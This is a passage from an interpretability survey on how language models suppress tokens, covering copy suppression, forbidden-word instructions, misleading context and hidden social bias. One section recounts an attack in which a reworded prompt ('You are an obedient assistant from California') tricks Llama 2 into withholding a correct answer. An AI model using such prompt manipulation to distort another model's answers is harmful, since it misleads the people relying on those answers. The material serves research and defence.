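Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found anti-induction heads in large models. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If "Barack Obama" occurs early in a text, the head raises the prediction of "Obama" after the next "Barack". An anti-induction head attends to the same "Obama" but lowers the prediction. McDougall and colleagues suspected that this was also copy suppression, with the anti-induction head lowering a prediction made by earlier induction heads. They scored heads from several model families on repeated sequences of random tokens and on the sentences about Mary and John. Among heads with positive scores on both tests, the two scores correlated strongly, and in GPT-2 small L10H7 scored highest on both. A researcher who had studied only one of these tasks could easily have thought L10H7 was specialised for it.

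The heads found in other models don't match the simple description of copy suppression as cleanly as L10H7 does. In GPT-2 medium, the weight test picked out two of the three heads that most strongly lowered the right name. McDougall and colleagues saw weaker copy suppression in Pythia, a family of open models, and heads with broadly negative output matrices in Llama models.

Researchers still don't know why training produces these heads. Most heads in GPT-2 small concentrate probability on fewer tokens, while L10H7 spreads it out and makes the model less overconfident. That fits the hedging theory, since more confidence in a right answer soon does little to reduce the loss, while a confident error still adds a lot to it. But the better calibration could also be a side effect of later heads correcting earlier ones, which may learn to copy too much because most words become more likely once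 they have appeared in a text. A third theory is that the heads offset a tendency to repeat the current token, which arises when a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia models also have these heads but use separate matrices.

### Copying comes first in training

If suppressing heads correct earlier copying, they should not appear before the copying does. *Copying Before Suppression* tested three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, on the sentences about Mary and John throughout training. All three preferred the repeated name, "John", for a period early in training. In the 160M model, this preference was strongest after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, when the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name averaged −0.753.

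The study traced part of this error to a set of attention heads, which it chose on one group of prompts and tested on another. Replacing their outputs at the last token with averages from sentences without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.804 in the 160M model, 0.285 in the 410M model and 0.381 in the 1B model. When the study changed only the name that these heads read at its first mention, their contribution moved to the new name. The heads were copying the name they read, and it outweighed the correct one. Ablating them could therefore help "Mary" even if no component was blocking it.

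The head that later does most to correct the error was almost inactive at this stage. In the 160M model, this head is L8H9. At the low point, less than 1% of its attention went to the second "John". That share rose to 85% a thousand steps later and 93% by the end of training. Its direct contribution along the repeated name's unembedding direction went from −0.03 to −1.34 and then to −6.22.

Mean-ablating this head in the finished model reduced the logit difference by 2.66, although the model still chose the right name 78% of the time. Copying the head's final weights into the 2,000-step model raised the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.849, 35% of the way to its final value. The same intervention moved it 68% of the way in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model. The head's weights evidently matter a lot, but other parts of the model also have to develop.

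The copying theory predicts this order, but the order doesn't establish that L8H9 is a copy suppressor in McDougall and colleagues' sense, because a head that lowers a repeated name could be responding to the repetition and not to a prediction. It is also unknown why copying develops first. Ablation can have opposite effects on heads that both push down a name already in the sentence. Removing a negative head from GPT-2 small increases the right name's lead, while removing L8H9 from Pythia reduces it.

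### Lists without repetition

A model that lists three cities in a country has to avoid repeating itself. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct do this by retrieving all the answers and pushing down those already given, rather than by retrieving a different answer each time. They used questions about countries' cities, artists' songs and actors' films.

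Yan and Jia converted the output of each attention and MLP layer directly into logits. In the middle layers, attention copied the subject, such as the country, to the position where the model predicts its next token. From the middle to the later layers, the MLP layers raised the logits of all three answers, including any that the model had already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowered the logits of the earlier answers. To find which tokens caused this, Yan and Jia decoded only the part of the attention output that came from a chosen token, and found that each earlier answer triggered its own suppression. They also compared the MLP outputs before and after blocking attention from the last position to the earlier answers. The comparison indicated that the MLP layers amplify the suppression.

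The analysis covers only lists in which all three answers were correct. For Llama, that meant 73% of the countries but just 13% of the artists, so the mechanism may work differently where the model is less accurate. Where the mechanism holds, removing the late suppression should bring back "Los Angeles", a correct answer that the model had already output a few words earlier.

### Suppression on instruction

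In *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), unlike in the cases so far, the prompt explicitly told the model to withhold something. It asked Llama 2 chat models for a truthful one-word answer but forbade a particular word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the forbidden word could be "California", the right answer, or "Florida", a wrong one. Forbidding the right answer cut its odds more than a thousandfold on average in the 7-billion-parameter model. The model then usually gave whatever had ranked next after the right answer and its close variants, as expected if the ban pushes down the top candidate and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged.

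The 7B model's final vector is a sum of 1,057 terms: the embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers. To measure each term's part in the ban, Wang and colleagues took its value $r_i$ from the run in which the right answer was forbidden ($p_c$) and inserted it into the sum from the run in which a wrong answer was forbidden ($p_{nc}$):

$$\text{LO}_a\Big(r_i(p_c) + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(p_{nc})\Big) - \text{LO}_a\Big(\sum_j r_j(p_{nc})\Big)$$

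$\text{LO}_a$ is the logarithm of the odds of the right answer $a$. Inserting the outputs of the 35 most suppressive components, 28 heads and 7 MLP layers, lowered $\text{LO}_a$ as much as the real ban did. The number was 36 for the 13B model and 34 for the 70B model. The analysis covered only facts for which the ban had reduced the odds at least a hundredfold. Because the experiment inserted suppression instead of removing it, it shows that 35 outputs are enough to push the answer down, but not that ablating them under a ban would bring it back.

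The ten most important heads had weights that tended to push down any token they attended to, and they gave 19.6% of their attention to the forbidden word on average, compared with 0.9% for the other heads. But attention to the forbidden word is a poor guide to which heads suppress it. The strongest head, L18H9, gave the word 57.1% of its attention, while L31H27, another of the 28, gave it 0.04%. A head outside the group attended to the word more than L31H27 did and had more suppressive weights.

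The suppressing heads also attended more to the forbidden word when it was the right answer. The instruction alone can't explain this, since it bans a word whether or not that word is the right answer. A head that responds partly to what the model is about to output would behave this way, as L10H7 does in GPT-2 small.

Wang and colleagues exploited the imprecision of these heads. The 7B model answered "California" with a probability of 96.3% when the forbidden word was the irrelevant "floor". When they changed the opening of the prompt to "You are an obedient assistant from California", the probability fell to 17.7% and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Replacing the strongest suppressing head's output with its output from the unaltered prompt raised the probability of "California" to 37.3%. Doing the same for the top three heads raised it to 59.9%, and adding four MLP layers raised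 it to 94.3%. This is very direct evidence that the model had the right answer and that identifiable components suppressed it. But the suppression was a malfunction, since no instruction had forbidden "California". The attack also worked on the 13B model, while a less thorough search found no successful attack on the 70B model.

More recent work on instructed suppression has looked mainly at what remains inside the model. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", with or without an instruction not to mention a white bear. Across 17 concepts, probes detected the concept most strongly when the prompt asked for it, somewhat less when the prompt banned it, and much less when the prompt left it out. The stronger detection for banned concepts than for omitted ones is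 unsurprising, because any prompt that names a concept will lead the activations to represent it. The effect persisted when the prompt described the animal without naming it, but a description also conveys the concept.

Ramnauth and Scassellati found that a few attention heads in the middle layers attended more to a concept's tokens when the prompt banned the concept than when it requested it, though average attention was lower. Text generated under a ban was also slightly closer in meaning to the concept than text from prompts that never mentioned it. They describe this evidence as correlational and leave open whether these traces play a causal role. Ablating the heads would be one way to test whether they enforce the ban, keep track of it or do neither.

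### When a suppressed token is not a concealed belief

The word "love" in the proverb meets the strict definition of suppressed information, but it is a poor first guess, and L10H7 improves the prediction by lowering its logit. A logit that rises after an ablation may therefore belong to an error that the model normally corrects rather than a belief that it conceals.

Copy suppression also complicates the comparison between Maria and Mario. Suppose the text reads "Maria said she was tired. Maria put down the phone because". The early components again favour "she" over "he" by 3.0, and a late copy-suppressing head subtracts 2.8 from that difference because "she" is both predicted and already in the text. In the Mario version, "he" replaces "she" in the text, so the head suppresses "he" and adds 2.8 to "she" relative to "he". A head that counteracts gender would produce the same numbers, so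 changing the name would not distinguish it from a copy-suppressing head.

Two further comparisons would help show whether the head suppresses repeated words or gender stereotypes. If the earlier pronoun triggers the head, deleting the first sentence should remove most of its effect. The head should also act on pairs of words unrelated to gender, such as "tea" and "coffee", whenever the model is about to repeat one of them. This ambiguity is likely to be common in tests for bias, because many print the possible answers in the question. A copy-suppressing head can then lower the probability of whichever answer the model favours, and ablating the head will strengthen that preference whether or not it is a stereotype.

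## Can ablation bring back a correct answer that the prompt overrode?

A prompt can lead a model away from an answer it would otherwise give by including examples with wrong labels, a document that contradicts what the model learned in training, or a question based on a false claim. If the model repeats the error and an ablation then restores the right answer, the prompt may have suppressed that answer, or it may only have strengthened a wrong one. In the second case, removing the wrong answer would make the right one the model's top choice without changing the right answer's own support.

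### Examples with wrong labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models a series of labelled examples followed by a new item to classify. In some prompts they swapped the labels by a fixed rule, so that, for instance, every vegetable was labelled "sport". Their 14 main datasets covered tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and sorting news by topic. With 40 examples per prompt, GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate with swapped labels than with correct ones. In tasks with more than two labels, its preference for the label that the swapping rule predicted roughly doubled over the 40 examples, which shows that it wasn't simply guessing.

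Halawi and colleagues looked for where the error arose by applying the logit lens after every layer and scoring the predictions. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same for correct and swapped labels. Past a certain depth, it tended to rise with correct labels and fall with swapped ones. In GPT-J, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, and the prediction after layer 16 was more accurate than the full model's on all but one dataset. They called this pattern overthinking and found it in all eleven models they tested.

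The better predictions in the middle layers seem to depend on what the model learned about the task in training. In a sentiment dataset, Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", which mean nothing without the examples. On misleading prompts, stopping early was still more accurate than running the full model, but no longer more accurate than chance.

They then zeroed the attention heads, the MLP layers or both in the later part of each model. The table shows average percentage accuracy with swapped labels, and the standard error is about 1.5 points.

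| Model | Full model | Late heads zeroed | Late MLP layers zeroed | Both zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |

In GPT-J, zeroing the late heads helped as much as removing the late layers, and accuracy with correct labels fell only from 65.5% to 64.5%. Zeroing the late heads did not help in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. After the ablation, GPT-J was still about 17 points less accurate with swapped labels than with correct ones, so the late heads account for only part of the error.

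Halawi and colleagues suspected heads that work like induction heads but copy false labels. Such a head would attend to the labels of earlier examples that belong to the same class as the new item. They scored each head $h$ by the attention it paid to those labels, minus the attention it paid to the labels of other classes:

$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\,\text{same class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{i:\,\text{other class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$$

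Here $x$ is the new item, $y_i$ the label of example $i$, and $K$ the number of possible labels. They computed the score on a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals, and zeroed the five heads in GPT-J with the highest scores. Across the 14 other datasets, this reduced the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels by 38.9% on average and lowered accuracy with correct labels only slightly. Zeroing five random heads barely helped and sometimes widened the gap.

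Halawi and colleagues also decoded what the five heads write into the residual stream. On average, these heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The five heads therefore fully qualify as false induction heads, because they both attend to the misleading labels and promote them.

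These heads are a poor example of suppression because they add support to a competitor, as did the heads that copied the repeated name early in Pythia's training. The figure of 6.5 does not rule out that they also reduce support for the right label, but copying alone is enough to explain the result. Halawi and colleagues say the ablation may have left much of the gap in place because other components contribute to the error, or because setting heads to zero itself does damage. They suggest mean ablation to remedy the damage.

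Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, reproduced the overthinking pattern, a late drop in accuracy, in the newer Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They let the model answer from the first layer at which its confidence passes a threshold, instead of removing heads. If no layer passes, the model answers the question without the examples. This is a practical safeguard, but it provides less evidence about the mechanism than head ablation does, because stopping early discards everything the later layers do.

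Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied a much smaller conflict. Their prompts gave several worked examples of an unknown arithmetic operation, one of which used the wrong operation. Across two tasks and four models, one bad example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right to a wrong answer, the wrong operation accounted for 81% of the errors. Probes found traces of both operations from the early and middle layers onwards, while the logit lens showed confident predictions only in the late layers.

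Jiao and colleagues looked for early and middle heads that attended strongly to one example and changed their output when that example was wrong. They also looked for late heads whose support shifted most from the right operation to the wrong one. Ablating five to ten heads from one of these groups improved accuracy by up to 11.1% in relative terms in Llama-3.2-3B and 10.3% in Qwen3-0.6B, but by only 0.9% to 1.9% in Qwen3-4B. Ablating random heads lowered accuracy in every model, which makes the small gains more credible.

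These models performed at chance without examples, so the right operation could only have come from the prompt. Ablation in this experiment makes the model less sensitive to one bad example, so that the good ones have more influence, rather than bringing back stored knowledge.

### Context against stored knowledge

When a prompt contradicts a fact that the model learned in training, the correct answer comes from the model's memory rather than the prompt. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" and kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement. With the false statement included, GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer 59.2% of the time and the false one from the prompt 40.8% of the time.

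Jin and colleagues traced the conflict to attention heads in the middle and later layers. Memory heads bring the stored answer to the position where the model makes its prediction, and context heads bring the answer from the prompt. They ranked the heads by path patching, using a second version of each prompt with a placeholder in place of the false capital. A head's score was the change in the context answer's probability minus the change in the stored answer's probability. They then zeroed a small percentage of the heads that worked against the source they wanted the model to use.

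In GPT-2 XL, pruning raised use of the stored answer to 97.9% and reduced use of the context answer to 0.6%. Averaged over eight models, pruning some heads raised use of stored knowledge from 49.7% to 93.7%, while pruning others raised use of the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Pruning heads chosen on questions about capitals also changed answers about official languages, countries and continents, though the effect was usually smaller.

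Removing the false answer supplied by the context does not guarantee that the true, stored answer returns. Jin and colleagues compared path patching with a simpler, gradient-based way of choosing which heads to prune. In GPT-2 XL, pruning the heads chosen by gradients cut the context answer from 40.8% to 9.8% of responses, a drop of 31 points, but the stored answer gained only 13.2 points. The remaining 17.8% of responses gave some other answer. Even with the heads chosen by path patching, 15.8% of responses gave some other answer when Jin and colleagues pruned those heads on questions about official languages.

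A low rate of other answers also does not show that pruning released a suppressed answer. Before pruning, GPT-2 XL always chose one of the two capitals, so the true capital was probably already in second place whenever the false one won. Jin and colleagues also decoded the heads' outputs and found that context heads tended to write the context answer, which suggests that these heads promote a competing answer, much as false induction heads do. Their ranking score cannot confirm this, because a head scores equally well by promoting the false capital or by lowering the true one.

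Later work has complicated the division into memory heads and context heads. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that one component can contribute to both stored and contextual knowledge, which it calls superposition, and that this limits what simple interventions can do. Its method runs the model twice to reduce the problem. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a review of this research, notes that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. A head that appears to suppress the correct answer in one prompt may therefore support it when the prompt is reworded.

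Removing a context head can also change what later heads attend to. In medical vision-language models, *CRAFT* (2026) removed a group of "arbitration heads" and found that later layers attended less to misleading text in the prompt. In such an experiment, these later changes may do as much to restore the answer as the loss of the heads' own outputs.

In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) come closest to testing whether context merely outweighs stored knowledge or interferes with its retrieval. They gave vision-language models a false statement about a person, building or artwork, then named the subject or showed a picture of it, and asked a question. Most of the models relied on stored knowledge more often when the subject was pictured than when it was named. Gemma-3-12B, for example, gave the stored country for 2% of buildings when they were named and 83%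 when they were pictured.

Earlier studies had found that MLP layers retrieve facts at the tokens that name the subject. These layers might simply push the stored answer less strongly for named subjects, so that the context wins easily. Alternatively, the named subject's tokens might attend to the false statement, and this might stop the MLP layers from retrieving the fact. Paraselli and colleagues tested these explanations in two steps:

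1. They stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the false statement, in all layers up to a chosen depth. For named subjects, the model's preference moved strongly towards the stored answer.
2. They repeated the blocking but held the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to their values from the ordinary run. Most of the shift disappeared.

Blocking attention from the subject's tokens to the false statement therefore changes the output of the MLP layers, and this change accounts for most of the shift. Blocking had little effect when the subject was shown in a picture. Paraselli and colleagues argue that the model takes longer to recognise a picture, so the false statement arrives too late to interfere.

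This is better evidence of interference than a restored answer alone, because it shows how the prompt's effect passes from attention to the MLP layers. Paraselli and colleagues measured preference as $\log P(\text{stored}) - \log P(\text{context})$. They note that this value can also change when the model shifts to unrelated answers, but report that a check found little of this.

It is less clear that the experiment released latent information. If the MLP layers retrieve the fact only after the researcher blocks the false statement, the fact may not have been in the activations during the ordinary run. In that case, the intervention would have allowed a retrieval that the prompt had prevented. Researchers could tell these cases apart by looking for the fact in the activations of the ordinary run.

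### The Minerva-7B study

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, first examined the model's ordinary run, without ablation. They studied Minerva-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on roughly equal amounts of Italian and English text. They paired each of 25 well-known facts with a falsehood and presented every falsehood in five ways. The presupposed version includes the falsehood in a question about something else, such as "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The other four assert or suggest the falsehood, then ask for the truth.

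Whenever the model went along with the falsehood, Davide and Collovà used the Jacobian lens to look for the true name, here "Paris". They classed the prompt as suppressed if the name was among the lens's ten highest-ranked tokens in any of layers 19 to 29 of the model's 32 layers.

| Framing | Wrong answers, out of 25 | Classed as suppressed | Corrected by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presupposed | 18 | 18 | 8 |
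| Made-up source | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Appeal to consensus | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| False premise | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Leading question | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 25 | 11 |

The gap between the presupposed framing and the others is the study's clearest behavioural result, and it doesn't depend on the lens. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the framing, because the question changes too. The presupposed question is about London's population, which a model can answer without considering what the capital of France is, while the other questions are about the disputed fact itself.

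A correct name in the lens's top ten is evidence of latent information, but not of suppression. The lens may also pick up names that only fit the topic. Davide and Collovà report that, for a question about the Mona Lisa, the lens showed competing painters at an early layer, and they give no false-positive rate for the lens.

### Removing the false name

For each of the 25 prompts, Davide and Collovà removed the false name's Jacobian lens direction from the residual stream at every token position in layers 19 to 29 and had the model generate a new answer. They repeated the experiment with other directions.

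| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Outputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| False name | 11 of 25 | 22 |
| Random direction | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated token | 0 | 3 |
| True name | 0 | 12 |
| Probe direction | 0 | 3 |

Removing the false name did not correct 14 of the answers. Five of these partly improved, six were no better, and three got worse. In those three cases, the model had given a wrong but informative answer before the removal and gave no answer after it.

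Two people judged the answers from the false-name and random arms without knowing which arm each came from. They agreed on whether an answer was corrected in 84% of the false-name cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (a measure of agreement that allows for chance). Before reconciling their differences, they counted 13 and 11 corrections. They agreed on the five detailed categories only 68% of the time, so the count of three degraded answers is less certain than the count of eleven corrections. For the remaining arms, Davide and Collovà relied on an automatic search for the true name, which tends to overcount corrections, so its counts of zero are fairly reliable.

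The eleven corrections cover only eight facts. Four of the corrections concern the fact that the kidneys, not the liver, filter blood. These include all three corrections outside the presupposed framing, so the evidence outside that framing comes from a single fact. Davide and Collovà report a p-value of 0.001 for the comparison with the random direction, but their calculation treats the prompts as independent. Counting each fact once gives eight corrections against none for the random direction and a p-value of about 0.008, so the difference remains statistically significant.

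They also confirmed that the edit usually stops the model from writing a particular name. On 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, removing the true name's direction eliminated the name from 99 answers, while removing a random direction eliminated it from three. The rest of the sentence often stayed intact, as in "The Mona Lisa was painted by an Italian artist named Italian painter".

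### The probe that changed nothing

For comparison, Davide and Collovà trained a linear probe to distinguish true premises from false ones, using 640 prompts built from 64 other facts. The probe reached its highest accuracy, 77%, at layer 10. Removing its direction restored none of the 25 answers. Davide and Collovà conclude that decoding a property does not imply control over what the model writes.

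That conclusion is sound in general, but this experiment supports it only weakly. The ablation removed the probe's direction only in layers 19 to 29, where probe accuracy was about 61%, and not at layer 10. By layer 19 the model may already have used the information or copied it into other directions. Refitting a probe after the ablation could reveal such copies.

The probe also differs from the lens in that it learned only whether a premise was false, which does not favour Paris over Madrid. If anything, removing a signal that marks a premise as false could make the model more likely to accept it. The difference between eleven corrections and none is therefore a comparison between deleting a specific name and deleting a general judgement.

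### Release or elimination

Suppose Minerva is about to name the French capital, and its logits are 5.0 for "London", 3.5 for "Paris" and 3.0 for "Madrid". "Paris" is in second place, but nothing in the model is suppressing it. Removing the unembedding direction of "London" from the final vector sets the logit for "London" to 0, and "Paris" then has the highest logit.

The outcome would look the same if the false name had activated a component that lowers "Paris". Removing "London" would then also switch off this component, and the logit of "Paris" might rise to 5.5. The percentages below are shares of the combined probability of the three names.

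| | "London" | "Paris" | "Madrid" | "Paris" minus "Madrid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 5.0 (74%) | 3.5 (16%) | 3.0 (10%) | 0.5 |
| Elimination | 0.0 (2%) | 3.5 (61%) | 3.0 (37%) | 0.5 |
| Release | 0.0 (0.4%) | 5.5 (92%) | 3.0 (8%) | 2.5 |

In both cases the model writes "Paris", its probability rises sharply, and its logit overtakes that of "London". The last column distinguishes them. Elimination leaves the true name where it was relative to the other candidates, whereas release raises it above them. A more reliable version of the measurement uses several names that fit the question but are neither the true answer nor the planted one:

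$$R = z_{\text{true}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} z_c$$

A researcher would compute $R$ with and without the ablation, at the position where the name appears and with the same preceding text. If the model generated its own text in each run, the sentences could differ before the name, and the logits would not be comparable.

Even $R$ needs a correction, because removing one token's direction also shifts tokens with similar directions. At the final vector, the formula for directional ablation gives a token $u$ with unembedding row $w_u$ the new logit

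$$z_u' = z_u - z_{\text{false}}\,\frac{w_u \cdot w_{\text{false}}}{\lVert w_{\text{false}} \rVert^2}$$

The table assumes that the rows are perpendicular. If the fraction is instead 0.1 for "Paris" and 0.3 for "Madrid", then "Paris" falls from 3.5 to 3.0 and "Madrid" from 3.0 to 1.5. The gap between them widens from 0.5 to 1.5 even though no later component has changed its output. The researcher should subtract this direct effect, because only a further increase in the gap indicates that later components responded to the removal in a way that favours the true name.

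Davide and Collovà did not make this measurement. They judged the new answers by their text and report neither the logit nor the rank of the true name after ablation. Their controls cannot replace the measurement, because they show that deleting the false name matters, which both explanations assume. Removing a random direction or an unrelated token leaves the false name in place, and removing the true name removes the answer that would have to return. Elimination and release therefore both predict no corrections in any of these controls.

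Several results fit elimination well. In 20 of the 25 prompts, the true name reached the lens's top five in at least one of the layers examined, so it was often close behind. They also repeated the ablation with the false name's plain unembedding direction, which simply lowers that name's score, whereas the Jacobian direction takes the later layers into account. By the automatic count, the plain direction restored the true name in 12 cases and the Jacobian direction in 13, and nine of the new answers were identical.

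Elimination is even easier when the question presupposes the false claim. The expected answer to "In which year did Newton publish the theory of relativity?" is a year, so Einstein's name appears only if the model restates the premise. If "Newton" is unavailable, the model has to put another name in its place, and Einstein is an obvious candidate.

The ablation may still have released a suppressed answer. It acted on eleven layers and on every position in the prompt, which changed the input to later components, and some of them may have stopped suppressing the true name. But the eleven corrections show only that the right answer was available to the model once the false name was gone, not that anything had been suppressing it.

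The same comparison would make the older results clearer. In Halawi and colleagues' tasks with three or more labels, release would raise the right label above labels that the swapped examples did not favour. Jin and colleagues could have compared the true capital with a third city as well as with the false one.

A simple extra control would be to ban the false name at the output. A researcher can set its logit to $-\infty$ at each step, without editing any activations, and let the model write its answer again. The ban is pure elimination, since the rest of the computation is unchanged until the model writes a different word. If it produced the same eleven corrections in Minerva, the edits inside the model would have added nothing. Any answer that the internal ablation corrected and the ban did not would be worth examining for release.

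## Can a bias that a model encodes but does not show be made visible in its logits?

A test for hidden social bias has to compare pairs of prompts that are identical except for a social group, because the bias is a difference in how the model responds to them. There is no single token that ablation should bring back, as there is when a prompt overrides a known fact. Without ablation, both prompts in a pair should produce nearly the same answer logits. If some component suppresses the difference, weakening that component should make the logits diverge.

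### Building a bias direction

The starting point is a set of matched prompts. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft, wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in a pair gave the same income, credit score, location and loan. Only the name changed, from one of 15 associated with Black Americans to one of 15 associated with White Americans. At each layer $\ell$, the average difference between the paired activations gives the direction:

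$$d_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell(x^{\text{Black}}) - h_\ell(x^{\text{White}})\big], \qquad v_\ell = \frac{d_\ell}{\lVert d_\ell \rVert}$$

Tripathy and Buckmann read the activations at the last token, where the model gives its decision. Karvonen and Marks (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025) averaged them over all token positions instead. They also divided each entry of the difference by its standard deviation, which stops a few highly variable entries from dominating the direction.

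The subtraction cancels what the two versions share, but it keeps every systematic difference between them. If the names in one group are rarer or split into more tokens, the direction will partly reflect that difference. The basic check is to compute the coordinate $h \cdot v$ for names and prompt templates not used to build the direction, and see whether it still separates the groups. Another useful check is to build placebo vectors from pairs in which both names come from the same group. Tripathy and Buckmann did this and found that the placebo vectors were much shorter than the vectors between groups.

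Karvonen and Marks built their directions from short synthetic scenarios and applied them to real resumes, where editing the activations along these directions reduced bias. The edits also reduced bias on anonymised resumes whose only hint of race was a college alumni network, such as Howard's or Georgetown's. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal prestige and region as well as race.

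A direction can pass all these checks and still have little influence on the output. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) studied language models that make recommendations. Compressing a gender direction reduced the internal difference between prompts about women and men, but the recommendations did not become more alike to the same degree.

Projecting the direction onto the output tokens gives a first idea of how it could affect the logits. Ignoring normalisation, the vector $W_U v$ lists how much one unit along $v$ adds to each token's logit. For a direction from an earlier layer, $W_U J_\ell v$ includes the average effect of the layers in between. Pronouns at the top of the list would suggest that the direction tracks gender itself, while occupations or character traits would suggest a stereotype. Representing gender is not in itself a bias, since a model needs to do so to choose the right pronoun.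 For a mortgage decision, the direct effect again depends on $(w_{\text{approve}} - w_{\text{deny}})\cdot v$.

The test also needs a prediction of which group the hidden bias would favour. One source is the base model, which is the same model before it was trained to follow requests (instruction tuning). *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared how strongly models linked occupations with male or female pronouns before and after this training. The biases before and after had a correlation above 0.98 for the Mistral and Falcon models. But a base model may be unable to do the task. The base version of Tripathy and Buckmann's main model approved every application, so a prediction would have to come from its logits.

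### The exposing test

Let $\Delta(x) = z_{\text{approve}} - z_{\text{deny}}$ be the logit difference for one application. The quantity of interest is how much it depends on the group:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x^{\text{White}}) - \Delta(x^{\text{Black}})\big]$$

The test has four steps:

1. For each component after the layer where the direction appears, compare its average output for the two groups. If the difference between these outputs points against $v$, the component is a candidate. So is a component whose direct contribution to $G$ opposes the predicted bias, since it could cancel the effect of the group signal without touching $v$.
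2. Dampen the candidates' response to the prompt in steps, for example to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, and leave their constant offset in place.
3. Measure $G$ at each step, on pairs that played no part in choosing the candidates.
4. Measure preferences that should not change, such as how strongly the decision depends on the credit score.

Suppose the rest of the model contributes 0.8 to $G$ and one late head contributes −0.7, so the output shows a gap of 0.1. If no later component reacts, scaling the head's contribution by a fraction $\alpha$ gives $G = 0.8 - 0.7\alpha$. The gap grows to 0.45 at half strength and 0.8 at zero. For two borderline applications, removing the head entirely would move the approval probabilities from 51% and 49% to 60% and 40%.

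The four cases that look alike from outside predict different results:

| Group information | Before dampening | As dampening increases |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No direction separates new pairs, and $G$ is near zero | $G$ stays near zero |
| Unused | A direction separates new pairs, but $G$ is near zero | The groups may move further apart along $v$, but $G$ stays near zero |
| Outweighed | $G$ is clearly above zero, but a stronger shared preference gives both applications the same decision | $G$ stays about the same |
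| Counteracted | A direction separates new pairs, but $G$ is near zero | $G$ grows in the predicted sense |

An outweighed bias is visible in the logits without ablation. To make it change decisions, a researcher would have to weaken the shared preference that outweighs it, for instance by choosing borderline applications. If the model encodes group information but doesn't use it, dampening a component that erases this information would separate the groups inside the model without changing the decision. This is the reason for measuring $G$ as well as the coordinate along $v$.

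Removing a bias direction can reduce a bias that the output expresses, but exposing an unexpressed bias requires removing whatever opposes it. In the example, suppose the late head gets its group information from $v$. Removing $v$ upstream would then remove both the 0.8 and the −0.7, and the gap would shrink from 0.1 to zero. This would look like a slight reduction in bias, even though the model contained a large bias and a mechanism that offset most of it. If the head gets that information from another direction, its −0.7 would remain and the bias would reverse.

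No published study appears to have run the exposing test in full. Most related experiments measure or reduce a bias that is already visible in the output.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) traced an expressed gender bias through GPT-2. For openings such as "The nurse said that", they divided the probability of "he" by that of "she". With "nurse", the probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the relative change, $13.1/0.14 - 1 = 92.6$.

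To find out how much of the effect passes through one part of the model, they kept the original sentence but gave that part, $z$, the value it takes in the altered sentence:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_{\text{original text},\; z\text{ from altered text}}}{y_{\text{original text}}} - 1\right]$$

The total effect on these sentences measures more than stereotyping. A model that assigned "he" and "she" equal probability for a nurse would have a ratio of 1. If its ratio for "man" were still 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1, mostly because it correctly uses "he" for a man.

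To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences that avoid this problem. In "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation "was caring" points to the nurse and "was screaming" to the farmer. They replaced "she" with "he" and measured how the preference between the continuations changed. This total effect was 0.25 in GPT-2 small and 1.05 in the largest version, compared with 0.07 in an untrained model. Changing the attention of 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The first six heads their search picked were in layers 4 and 5.

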